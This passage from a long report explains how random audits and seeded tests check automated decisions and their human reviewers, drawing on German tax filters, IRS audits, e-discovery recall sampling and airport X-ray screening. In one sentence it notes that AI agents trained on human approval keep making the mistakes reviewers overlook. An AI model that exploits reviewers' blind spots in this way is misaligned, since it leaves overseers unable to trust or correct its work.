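| Second household near work | 21% | 100% | 39% |
| Extra cost of meals | 43% | 34% | 36% |

The filter mostly compared amounts with thresholds and could not read the boxes where taxpayers described their expenses, so it accepted some people's health or car insurance as a work expense. The auditors checked commuting distances with an online route planner, which officials almost never did, even when the filter had flagged the claim.

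Errors below the thresholds were smaller but more numerous. The average doubtful amount was €333 for a commuting claim that the filter passed, and €630 for one that an official mishandled. For every 1,000 commuting claims, these figures imply about €132,000 in doubtful deductions passed by the filter and €91,000 passed by officials. A threshold based on the size of each claim can therefore miss a larger total than officials do.

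Some errors also carried over from year to year. Once an official had dealt with a flagged amount, the filter treated it as verified and compared the next year's claim with it. If a commuter claimed twice the actual distance to work and an official let it through once, the false distance would look normal from then on. The offices were supposed to recheck some items every few years, but some of these checks also applied only to amounts above a threshold.

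The states already planned to send 2% of cases to officials at random, partly to make the system unpredictable and partly to check its quality. Officials were meant to examine the whole return, though some offices told them to check only whether the details were consistent. In 79% of the randomly selected cases the auditors reviewed, officials had not followed up on details that needed explaining, such as a deduction claimed for a computer without accounting for private use.

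### What section 88(5) requires

A reform that took effect on 1 January 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a legal chapter on the subject, made random selection a legal duty. Section 88(5) of Germany's Fiscal Code, available in English in LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence* (2021), allows tax authorities to use automated risk management on four conditions:

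- The system must select "a sufficient number of cases" at random for officials to examine comprehensively.
- Officials must review the cases that the system flags.
- Officials must be able to pick other cases for full examination themselves.
- The authorities must regularly review whether the system is achieving its aims.

The section does not define a sufficient number. Rhineland-Palatinate selected 3% of cases at random, then cut the rate to 2% from the 2018 tax year to match the other states. The state makes more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so the 2% rate selects about 26,000 cases.

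The law does not define "regularly". The Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, commented on the draft reform in its *Bericht an den Finanzausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2015). It asked for fixed intervals and criteria for judging success, and warned that the draft's secrecy rule was open to interpretation and likely to cause disputes.

Under that rule, authorities may not publish details of the risk system if doing so could endanger consistent and lawful taxation. For example, if people knew that the filter passed claims for work equipment up to a certain amount, some would claim just below it. In *Modernisierung Besteuerungsverfahren*, the tax judges Lutter and Kreth (2015) objected that secret rules shift too much power from parliament to the administration. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, asked for as little secrecy as possible because tax offices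 must be able to keep working if the rules leak.

The secrecy rule also affects what auditors publish. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) notes that the auditors took the rule into account in writing the report. Random checks can partly make up for this secrecy, since an office could publish how many errors the checks find without revealing any thresholds. Publishing the 2% rate does little harm, because nobody can tell in advance which returns will be selected.

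### When officials don't examine the random cases

After the reform, the auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate looked at 488 randomly selected assessments and found that officials had handled 293 of them (60%) inadequately. The offices had set the tax too low by a net total of more than €175,000. Taxpayers now send few receipts unless an official asks for them, yet officials had taken steps to establish the facts in only one case in five. The auditors saw no difference in thoroughness between the randomly selected cases and those in which officials had to check only the flagged items.

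Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz reports that auditors in Bavaria and Berlin reached similar findings. The state tax authority replied that officials had handled most of the cases before new training and had since begun to correct more of the random cases.

An official has little reason to spend much time on a randomly selected tax return. The filter has often found nothing wrong with it, so an error seems unlikely, and the check may well cost more than it recovers. The check mainly provides information to the people who revise the filter's rules, which does not benefit an official with a backlog.

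Those revisions depend heavily on the random cases, which federal and state working groups use to decide which rules to change. Poor checks in one state can therefore affect the filter across the country. The auditors also found that in almost 40% of the cases they examined, the office had not recorded the taxpayer's original figures correctly, and officials had not marked their own changes. Anyone analysing those records later could mistake a corrected return for one that was right from the start.

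The auditors wanted officials to request the necessary receipts, document their reasoning and stop accepting claims merely because they seemed plausible. They also suggested that a supervisor approve each randomly selected case, which would help only if the supervisor did not rubber-stamp it too.

Bavaria's finance ministry considered special quality teams for random cases but rejected them, saying that no evidence from across the states showed they helped. The state's audit office (ORH) replied in *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2023) that no such evidence could be expected because only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams. According to a later update of the report, the ministry had turned to training and meetings instead by November 2024.

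### How selective labels keep a filter wrong

Tax offices also have the selective-labels problem, since they learn whether a return is correct only if an official examines it. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because it all comes from returns that the filter has already flagged.

A hypothetical tax office receives 10,000 returns a year and examines the 1,000 that its model scores as riskiest. Another 1,000 returns claim the cost of working from home. Errors in these claims used to be rare, but a change in the rules has confused people and 40% of them are now wrong. The example assumes that a full examination finds every error.

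| | Riskiest returns | Home-working claims | All other returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of returns | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Error rate the model predicts | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| True error rate | 30% | 40% | 2% |
| Errors | 300 | 400 | 160 |
| Errors found without random audits | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Random audits of 2% of unflagged returns | – | 20 | 160 |
| Errors those audits find, on average | – | 8 | 3 |

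Without random audits, officials see only that 30% of the returns they examine contain errors, as the model predicted. The model therefore appears well calibrated, even though it misses more errors than it catches. The data used to retrain it contain no home-working claims, so its prediction for them stays at 2% and officials don't examine them the next year either. If the software records every unexamined return as correct, the prediction may even fall.

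With random audits, the office finds about eight errors in 20 home-working claims, where the model predicted fewer than one, so it can examine all such claims the following year. It can also use the 11 errors found in 180 audits to estimate that the 9,000 unflagged returns contain about 550 errors. This is close to the true figure of 560, although a sample this small gives only a rough estimate.

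The random audits lose money at first. If each audit costs €50 and each error found recovers €200, the office spends €9,000 to recover about €2,200. But examining all the home-working claims the next year costs €50,000 and recovers €80,000. An office that judged random audits by what they recovered would abandon them before reaching that gain.

Careless random audits can be worse than none, because wrong claims that officials miss enter the data as verified, whereas unexamined returns only leave a gap. If 8 of the 20 home-working claims are wrong but officials notice only one error in five, they record one or two errors, and the model learns that about 8% of such claims are wrong instead of 40%.

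The German filters mostly apply rules that people write, but those people need the same missing information to know which rules to change. A tool like North Rhine-Westphalia's could have a similar problem if its developers trained it on past decisions. It might learn to recognise the returns that officials tend to accept, including those they accept without checking.

### Random audits in the United States

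The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used random audits for research since the 1960s. Under its first programme, auditors went through about 50,000 individual returns line by line every few years. The IRS planned a much larger round for 1994 returns but cancelled it in 1995 after objections to the cost and the burden on taxpayers.

Its successor, the National Research Program, began with about 46,000 individual returns for 2001. To reduce the burden, the IRS first compared each return with information it already had, such as reports from employers and banks. Auditors then concentrated on what this information could not confirm, and did not contact some taxpayers. Starting with 2006 returns, the IRS moved to samples of about 13,000 a year and combined several years to get more precise results.

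The IRS randomly selected roughly one return in 10,000, far below the German rate of 2%. Rhineland-Palatinate alone selects about twice as many random cases a year as the IRS did. But a small sample that auditors examine properly is more useful for research than a large one that officials skim.

Random selection can give some returns a higher chance than others. The IRS samples some groups more heavily, such as people with high incomes, because a proportional sample would contain few of them. It then weights the returns to correct for this, so that each return from a group sampled at ten times the usual rate counts a tenth as much. The results then cover all returns except those that had no chance of selection.

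The IRS uses the results of random audits to estimate underreported tax and to update the formulas that score ordinary returns for audit. Outside researchers can also use them to test how the agency chooses returns. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn and colleagues (2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. When they simulated choosing the returns with the most underreported tax instead, Black taxpayers were not audited at a higher rate. They needed the random audits to show this reliably, because ordinary audit data leaves out people whom the usual process passes over.

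Even careful auditors miss some errors. Random audits rarely detect money hidden in offshore accounts, for example, so they understate evasion by the very rich. A model trained on audit results will understate this evasion too, much as AI agents trained on human approval keep making the mistakes that reviewers overlook.

Part of the burden of random audits falls on people who have done nothing wrong. An ordinary audit usually starts from some sign of a problem, whereas a random one can require an honest taxpayer to find old receipts, take time off work and perhaps pay an accountant. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, has recommended that Congress compensate people whose research audits find nothing to change. This seems fair, because everyone benefits from the information but only a few people bear the burden of providing it.

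### What other laws ask of the reviewer

Section 88(5) requires authorities to test the system as a whole, while most other laws on automated decisions focus on the person who reviews an individual case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Baden-Württemberg's finance ministry cites Article 22 among the legal bases for its automated assessments and says taxpayers do not have to consent to them.

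An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Binns and Veale show that cases remain difficult when only some people's applications reach such a reviewer.

In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when one company produces a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored them. When the applicant asked for information about the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline of its method and argued that the lender had made the decision.

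The court ruled in December 2023 that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges reasoned that people would lose protection if only the lender's step counted, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

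This makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one. But a close match between scores and decisions does not by itself prove rubber-stamping, so a court would also need to know what else the lender considered and what happened when the score was wrong.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses the reviewer's role more directly. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also allows more kinds of solely automated decisions than the earlier law did, provided people can contest them and have a human intervene.

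Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under a separate article, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

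Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much. In Skitka's flight simulator, training people about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong automated advice, but no less likely to miss problems the system failed to flag. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A lender could employ trained staff with full authority to override the score and still not know whether they notice when it is wrong.

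### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in the 2022 article mentioned at the start of this report that such rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that provide for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can legitimise a faulty system, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person overseeing it. That person may also be blamed when a system they could not realistically correct goes wrong.

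Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting one. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it.

Some reviewers do make up for a system's errors, as Allegheny County's hotline staff did. This limits Green's claim but supports his remedy, because it took a study of actual decisions to show that oversight worked there. Staff could have followed every wrong score and still met a rule that only required a supervisor to approve each decision.

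Another reply is that a right to human review gives people somewhere to take a complaint, even if the first reviewer is careless. Nick van Terheyden got his blood test paid for only because a doctor outside Cigna eventually read his record. But the right helps only people who know something is wrong and are willing to pursue it. It doesn't catch errors in people's favour, which they have no reason to report and which account for most of the money at stake in the German audits.

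Section 88(5) comes closer to what Green wants, since it requires the authorities to check whether their system works. It is also open to his objection. A tax office can point to its 2% random sample as proof of quality even if officials barely looked at the returns in it. The auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate discovered such cursory checks only by re-examining the same returns. The law does not require anyone outside the tax authorities to repeat a share of the random checks.

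## Sampling the discarded pile in legal document review

Before trial in a US lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests, a process called discovery. A large company may hold millions of emails, so its lawyers use software to decide which ones people read. The rest form a discard pile, which nobody reads unless someone draws a sample from it. The opposing side has a strong interest in making sure such random checks are done properly, whereas nobody outside the German tax authorities has to repeat theirs.

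### How most documents go unread

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by the discovery specialist Douglas Forrest, describes what is probably the most widely used method:

1. Reviewers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant.
2. A classifier learns from these decisions and scores the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
3. Reviewers read the highest-scoring documents next, and the classifier updates its scores as they go.
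4. When few of the new documents turn out to be relevant, the reviewers stop.

Other systems use a fixed threshold. In an example in Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, a software manual, documents that score below 70 count as irrelevant.

Lawyers can greatly overestimate how many of the relevant documents they have found. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which experienced lawyers believed that their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%.

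A review's recall is the share of relevant documents that it finds. An elusion test draws a random sample from the discard pile to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of the pile that is relevant. A low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, 100,000 of a million documents are relevant. The review finds 55,000 of these and leaves the other 45,000 in a discard pile of 900,000. The elusion rate is only 5%, but the review has missed 45% of the relevant documents.

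In the 2018 case *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the defendants proposed discussing further searches if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain kinds of document were missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the discard pile instead. Their proposal was stronger, because people often cannot tell that a document is missing if they have never seen it.

In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that checking only the selected documents cannot establish an upper limit on how many relevant ones were missed. Two collections could differ only in their discard piles, with every discarded document irrelevant in one and relevant in the other. People who read only the selected documents would see the same thing in both, so they could not tell the collections apart by any calculation. The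 imaginary grants office likewise cannot judge its 7,000 low-scrutiny decisions from the other 3,000.

### What 300 random checks can show

Suppose a share p of the office's 7,000 low-scrutiny decisions are wrong. A randomly chosen decision is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, an auditor who samples 300 documents has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one error. The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error.

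The same formula shows what a sample without errors means. The usual 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the office finds no errors in 300 files, it can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Up to about 70 of the 7,000 decisions could still be wrong. Halving that limit requires twice as many checks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give exact sample sizes of 59 for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 598 for 0.5%.

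In an ordinary year, 1% of these decisions are wrong, so 300 checks find three errors on average. If the office treated any error as an alarm, the alarm would sound in about 95% of ordinary years. An alarm at eight or more errors is much more useful:

| True error rate | Average errors in 300 files | Chance of at least one | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 95% | 1% |
| 2% | 6 | Over 99% | 25% |
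| 3% | 9 | Over 99% | 68% |
| 5% | 15 | Over 99% | 98% |

The alarm would almost certainly detect the rise to 5% that did not show up in the office's ordinary records. It would usually miss a rise to 2%, the point at which opening every file becomes worthwhile. The office also has to set the alarm level before it sees the results, because otherwise a manager who finds nine errors could decide that only ten would be worrying.

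### The Broiler Chicken protocol

A price-fixing lawsuit against US chicken producers led to an influential set of rules for these checks. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) set out the procedure in an order signed by Maura Grossman, a discovery expert serving as the court's special master:

1. The side producing documents divides its collection into those that reviewers marked relevant, those that they marked irrelevant, and those that software excluded from human review.
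2. It draws random samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 from the three groups.
3. It mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of where each came from or how anyone marked it.
4. A lawyer who knows the case decides whether each document is relevant.
5. The producing side uses the results to estimate the number of relevant documents in each group, and from these the recall.

Under the order, if people read everything without such software, the samples are 500 documents they marked relevant and 2,500 they marked irrelevant. The order therefore does not rest on the assumption that people make fewer mistakes than software.

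Forrest shows why all three samples matter with an invented collection of five million documents:

| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents in the group | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test samples only the last group. If it takes the reviewers' 250,000 documents at face value, it gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. The full calculation is

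225,000 / (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000) = 37%

Forrest has advised plaintiffs in several large cases and chose an extreme example, in which 40% of the documents marked irrelevant are relevant. But he cites a 2024 comparison by Grossman and four colleagues in which a method based on elusion alone sometimes overestimated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. He reports that courts in lawsuits over Uber and over insulin prices rejected plans to use only an elusion test and instead required sampling like that in the chicken case.

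The order says an estimated recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but does not make that range a pass mark. The two sides must also consider what the missed documents say. Missing a single email arranging prices may make a review inadequate, even if missing a thousand copies of a newsletter might not.

The producing side gives its opponent a table of all 3,000 decisions, along with any relevant documents newly found in the sample, unless they are legally privileged. It does not have to share the documents that its expert marked irrelevant. Weiner and Backhouse (2019) quote a legal guide that calls disclosure of such documents one of the most contentious issues in this kind of review. Withholding them protects business secrets unrelated to the case, but the opponent cannot check whether the expert overlooked anything.

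### When reviewers reject what the software found

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared a language model with conventional review on 45,004 documents from the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Keeling, one of the researchers, describes the comparison in *Results Are In*, on the blog of the company that makes both tools. The language model took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time, while the conventional review took 24 people about 1,123 hours. An expert then read 1,000 random documents without seeing either system's answers and marked 73 as relevant. By his judgement, the language model had found 88% of the relevant documents and the team 64%.

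The team's own elusion test had indicated a recall of 100%, because its sample of the documents that the software discarded contained nothing relevant. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. The software had passed 97% of the relevant documents, or about 71 of the 73, to the reviewers, who kept only 47. Because an elusion test samples only what the software discarded, it can detect the two documents that the software left out but not the 24 that the reviewers rejected.

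The software achieved 97% by sending reviewers 34,409 documents, more than three-quarters of the collection, so the figure does not show that it was especially accurate. The reviewers had about two minutes per document on average, so many of the 24 were probably mistakes or disagreements by people who had read the document rather than rubber-stamping.

Cormack and Grossman also question whether the language model did better. The team's 64% counts only documents that both the software and the reviewers selected, while the language model's 88% was not subject to a reviewer check. If the same reviewers had the final say on both, recall would be 59.5% for the language model and 64% for the conventional software. Without the reviewers, recall would be 88% and 97%, respectively. Cormack and Grossman recommend an older machine-learning method, which they developed, over both, but their objection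 holds regardless.

The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so all these figures are imprecise. The 95% range is 52% to 75% for the team's recall and 78% to 94% for the language model's.

### When the auditor misses errors

The calculations for the grants office assumed a perfect auditor. One who catches a share d of errors sees an error rate of only p × d, which makes the system look better than it is. If the true rate is 5%, the alarm at eight errors performs as follows:

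| Share of errors the auditor catches | Average errors found in 300 files | Chance that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 98% |
| 80% | 12 | 92% |
| 50% | 7.5 | 48% |
| 20% | 3 | 1% |

The results in the last row look just like a perfect auditor's in an ordinary year. The German tax offices ran this risk when officials barely examined the randomly selected returns.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that an office can correct the upper limit on the error rate by dividing it by the lowest plausible value of d, the share of errors that auditors catch. If auditors catch at least half of all errors, a clean sample of 300 gives a limit of 2% instead of 1%. The office could estimate d with a seeded test or by having a second person re-examine part of the sample, but either method can overestimate d if everyone overlooks the same subtle errors.

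Auditors can also report errors that are not there. If they wrongly fault 1% of correct decisions, they will report about six errors in 300 files in an ordinary year instead of three. The alarm will then go off about 25% of the time, and the office may start to ignore it.

In legal review, people often disagree about what counts as an error. Redgrave's reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and he rejected 61% of those that they considered relevant. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by dividing the number of documents that both sides mark relevant by the number that at least one side does. The result was 0.32 here, and between 0.16 and 0.35 in earlier comparisons of professional reviewers. Even when one expert judged the same documents twice, the result was only 0.60 to 0.81. Cormack and Grossman conclude that recall measures agreement with a particular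 assessor, who can be wrong.

An elusion test can end without an agreed result. According to *Pretrial Order No. 44* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2020), the two sides met several times but could not agree on how many documents in the elusion sample were relevant. The defendants agreed to do more review instead.

### Hiding the system's answer from the auditor

After the blind reading, Redgrave's researchers showed the expert 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the language model had marked relevant. This time he could see the model's reasons and citations. He changed ten to relevant. Cameron adds in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert moved six more to "borderline".

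Keeling presents the ten changes as evidence that AI can help an expert find documents he missed. If those changes were correct, the expert had originally missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron points out that the model's reasons may instead have persuaded the expert to accept documents that were not relevant. The researchers had no second expert to settle the question. They also did not ask the expert to reconsider documents that he had marked relevant and the model had not, so the exercise could only move his answers towards the model's. He kept his original answer in 135 of the 151 cases, which suggests that he was not simply deferring to the model.

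Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the company that makes the tools, recommend a compromise in which the auditor first reads the sample without seeing the system's answers, then reviews the disagreements with those answers visible and logs every change. This lets the office correct real oversights without losing the independent result. The office should base its error-rate estimate mainly on the first reading, unless someone independent has confirmed the changes.

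An auditor may still be able to guess answers that have been hidden. Forrest notes that people who check only the discard pile know the system judged every document irrelevant, which may bias them towards agreeing. Mixing in documents from the other groups, as the chicken order requires, prevents this. The grants office could likewise mix its 300 files with some from the high-scrutiny group and remove the scores. However, the chicken order lets someone who took part in the original review serve as the expert, and that person may repeat an earlier mistake even without remembering the document.

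### Rare, concentrated and recent errors

A random sample is unlikely to include a rare but serious error. If one of the 7,000 decisions was to pay a huge fraudulent claim, a sample of 300 has about a 4% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to open 6,650 files.

The office cannot avoid this by searching in a cleverer order if it has no idea where the error is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit on the number of cases examined, which applies even to methods that choose each case based on earlier ones. Suppose a method can wrongly give the all-clear at most 5% of the time when there is an error, and must give it at least 95% of the time when there are none. To rule out even one error among the 7,000, it must examine at least 6,300 on average. The office therefore has to use what it knows about the stakes, for example by fully examining every unusually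 large grant.

Errors concentrated in a subgroup are easier to deal with. In the grants office, 35 of the 350 decisions about flats are wrong, as are 35 of the other 6,650. A simple random sample of 300 includes about 15 flats, with one or two errors among them, so the office would hardly notice that flats are a problem. The office can instead use a stratified sample, dividing the cases into groups and sampling each separately. If it checks 100 flats and 200 other applications, it finds about ten errors among the flats and one among the rest.

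Weighting the two groups by their true sizes, much as the IRS weights its random audits, gives

(10/100 × 350) + (1/200 × 6,650) ≈ 68 errors

which is close to the true 70.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes a sample of this kind in a study of race-blind charging, where software removes clues to a person's race from documents. A language model had checked 4,879 documents for remaining clues, such as names and physical descriptions, and a person reviewed a sample of its assessments. The researchers aimed to select 80 of the 2,081 short documents and 20 of the 2,798 long ones. Each sampled short document therefore represents about 26 short documents, and each sampled long one represents about 140 long ones.

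Stratifying loosens the limit on the overall error rate. If the office finds no errors in 100 flats and 200 other files, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method gives an overall upper limit of about 1.9%, compared with 1% for a simple sample of 300 with no errors. But the office can also put a limit of about 3.6% on the error rate for flats. The 15 flats in a simple sample could be free of errors even if the true rate for flats were 18%.

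The error rate can also change over time. If the office draws its whole sample in January and installers learn to fool the model in February, the office will not find out until the following year. It could instead check 25 files a month and raise an alarm if the latest three months contain three or more errors. At a 1% error rate, about 4% of these monthly checks would raise an alarm. After three months at 5%, the chance of an alarm would be 73%. The office would learn of the problem much sooner, but would have more false alarms over a year than with a single annual test.

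Forrest mentions that errors in document review may come from changed instructions, new reviewers, or new documents unlike the earlier ones. A test done at the start of a project may therefore not reflect accuracy in its last month.

The office also needs a new sample after it repairs the model. If it used the errors in the old sample to decide what to fix, the new model will do well on those files whether or not it does well on others.

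### How many cases to audit

In the grants office, a check costs €16 and finds 80% of errors, each of which would cost €1,000. In an ordinary year, auditing 300 low-scrutiny files costs €4,800 and prevents €2,400 in losses, for a net cost of €2,400. If the error rate has risen to 5% and stays there, checking all 7,000 files the next year would cost €112,000 and save €280,000, for a gain of €168,000. The audit has a 92% chance of detecting such a rise, so it is worth about €154,000 when one has happened. The audit therefore pays for itself if the chance of a rise in any year is above 2,400 / 154,000, or about 1.6%.

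The office can choose a sample size in the same way. Suppose the chance of a rise is 10% a year.

- With 100 files and an alarm at four errors, the chance of detecting the rise is 57%. Moving from 100 files to 300 adds a net cost of €1,600 in an ordinary year, but the better chance of detection is worth about €5,800.
- Moving from 300 files to 600 adds another €2,400. Even if it made detection certain, the improvement would be worth only about €1,400.

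A sample of around 300 is therefore sensible here. These figures leave out the cost of false alarms, which are rare at any of these sample sizes.

The best number depends more on the error rates the office wants to distinguish than on the number of cases. An office with 70,000 low-scrutiny cases would get almost the same chance of detection from 300 files and would have ten times as much to gain. A fixed percentage, such as the 2% used in German tax offices, can give a small office too few cases to learn from. An office with 700 low-scrutiny cases would audit 14, and even at a 5% error rate it would have only about a 44% chance of finding any errors. The chicken order sets fixed numbers instead, though the side producing the documents can object that those numbers are disproportionate.

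An audit can also help an organisation choose a threshold. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with 100,000 sentences and three thresholds, which would send 15%, 30% or 38% of them to human reviewers. Auditors check 300 sentences from each discard pile and find nothing relevant. Adjusted for testing three thresholds at once, the upper limits on missed relevant sentences are 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the collection. If the organisation can tolerate 1%, it should choose the second threshold, which meets that limit and gives reviewers 8,000 fewer sentences to read than the third.

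This works only if the system offers a range of thresholds. Cormack and Grossman found just two usable settings for the language model in the Redgrave study and no principled way to choose between them. Their method learns from 2,000 documents that reviewers have marked and estimates how many relevant documents a team would find at each threshold, so lawyers can see roughly how many more they would find by reading another thousand documents.

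## Planted test images in airport X-ray screening

Almost every bag that goes through an airport X-ray machine is harmless. A security officer called a screener looks at each X-ray image and decides within seconds whether the bag might contain a weapon or a bomb. Staff typically test suspicious bags for traces of explosives and search them by hand, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. A screener who stopped looking and cleared every bag would almost never be wrong, and it might be years before anyone noticed. Many airports therefore run a continuous seeded test, in which software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags.

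### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a similar experiment in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-rays of bags. They missed about 20% of the threats when there were 20 threats in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000. He compares this to looking for lions. Someone asked to watch for lions in a city park will glance around briefly and ignore a flash of light brown fur, but might search all day on safari.

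Training does not remove the effect. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which Wolfe's group had newly trained airport screeners examine five sets of bags. Threats were common only in the fourth set, where the screeners were better at spotting them. The improvement carried over to the fifth set, where threats were rare again.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers, or 30%. When six of them later read all 100 scans in a single session, they missed an average of 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic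 were found by all six.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the single session, the radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less motivated and therefore less accurate. But the radiologists may also have been more willing to report a cancer because a false alarm would harm nobody.

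The prevalence effect reduces the benefit of improving an algorithm. Suppose reviewers miss 12% of errors when 10% of recommendations are wrong, but 30% when only 1% are wrong. Cutting the algorithm's errors by 90% would then cut the errors reviewers miss by only 75%, from 12 per 1,000 cases to three.

### Why people miss rare targets

A screener can miss a knife by ending the search before looking at it, or by looking at it and mistaking it for something else. Both errors seem more likely when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner suggested that people search less and less thoroughly as they keep finding nothing. Eye tracking supports this. People look at fewer objects before moving on when targets are rare, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

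People also want stronger evidence before they say "yes". Suppose a dark shape is 20 times as likely to appear in a bag with a knife as in one without. If half of all bags contain knives, a bag with that shape has about a 95% chance of containing one. If 1% of bags do, the chance is only about 17%. It makes sense to doubt the shape more when knives are rare, but the decision to search the bag should also depend on how much harm a miss could do, and a 17% chance of a knife easily justifies a search. Wolfe writes that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they respond to rarity, so telling them that the search is important does not solve the problem.

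Psychologists distinguish a person's sensitivity, or how well they can tell targets from harmless objects, from their criterion, or how much evidence they need to say "yes". Suppose the apparent suspiciousness of harmless bags follows a bell curve, and bags with threats follow the same curve two standard deviations higher. A screener who sets the criterion halfway between the two averages misses 16% of threats and wrongly flags 16% of harmless bags. Raising the criterion by half a standard deviation increases misses to 31% and cuts false alarms to 7%, although sensitivity is unchanged.

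*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people used a much stricter criterion for reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (their sensitivity) did not change consistently. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in the criterion. This may be because journals favored striking results, in which case the true average shift is smaller.

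A habit of quickly pressing "no" cannot explain the whole shift. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 98% of bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms, as expected with a looser criterion, but they did not say "yes" any faster.

The rarity of each kind of target also affects detection. Players of the game Airport Scanner searched for 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to see. Still, often finding common items such as water bottles may not make a screener more alert to an unusual bomb.

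### How threat image projection works

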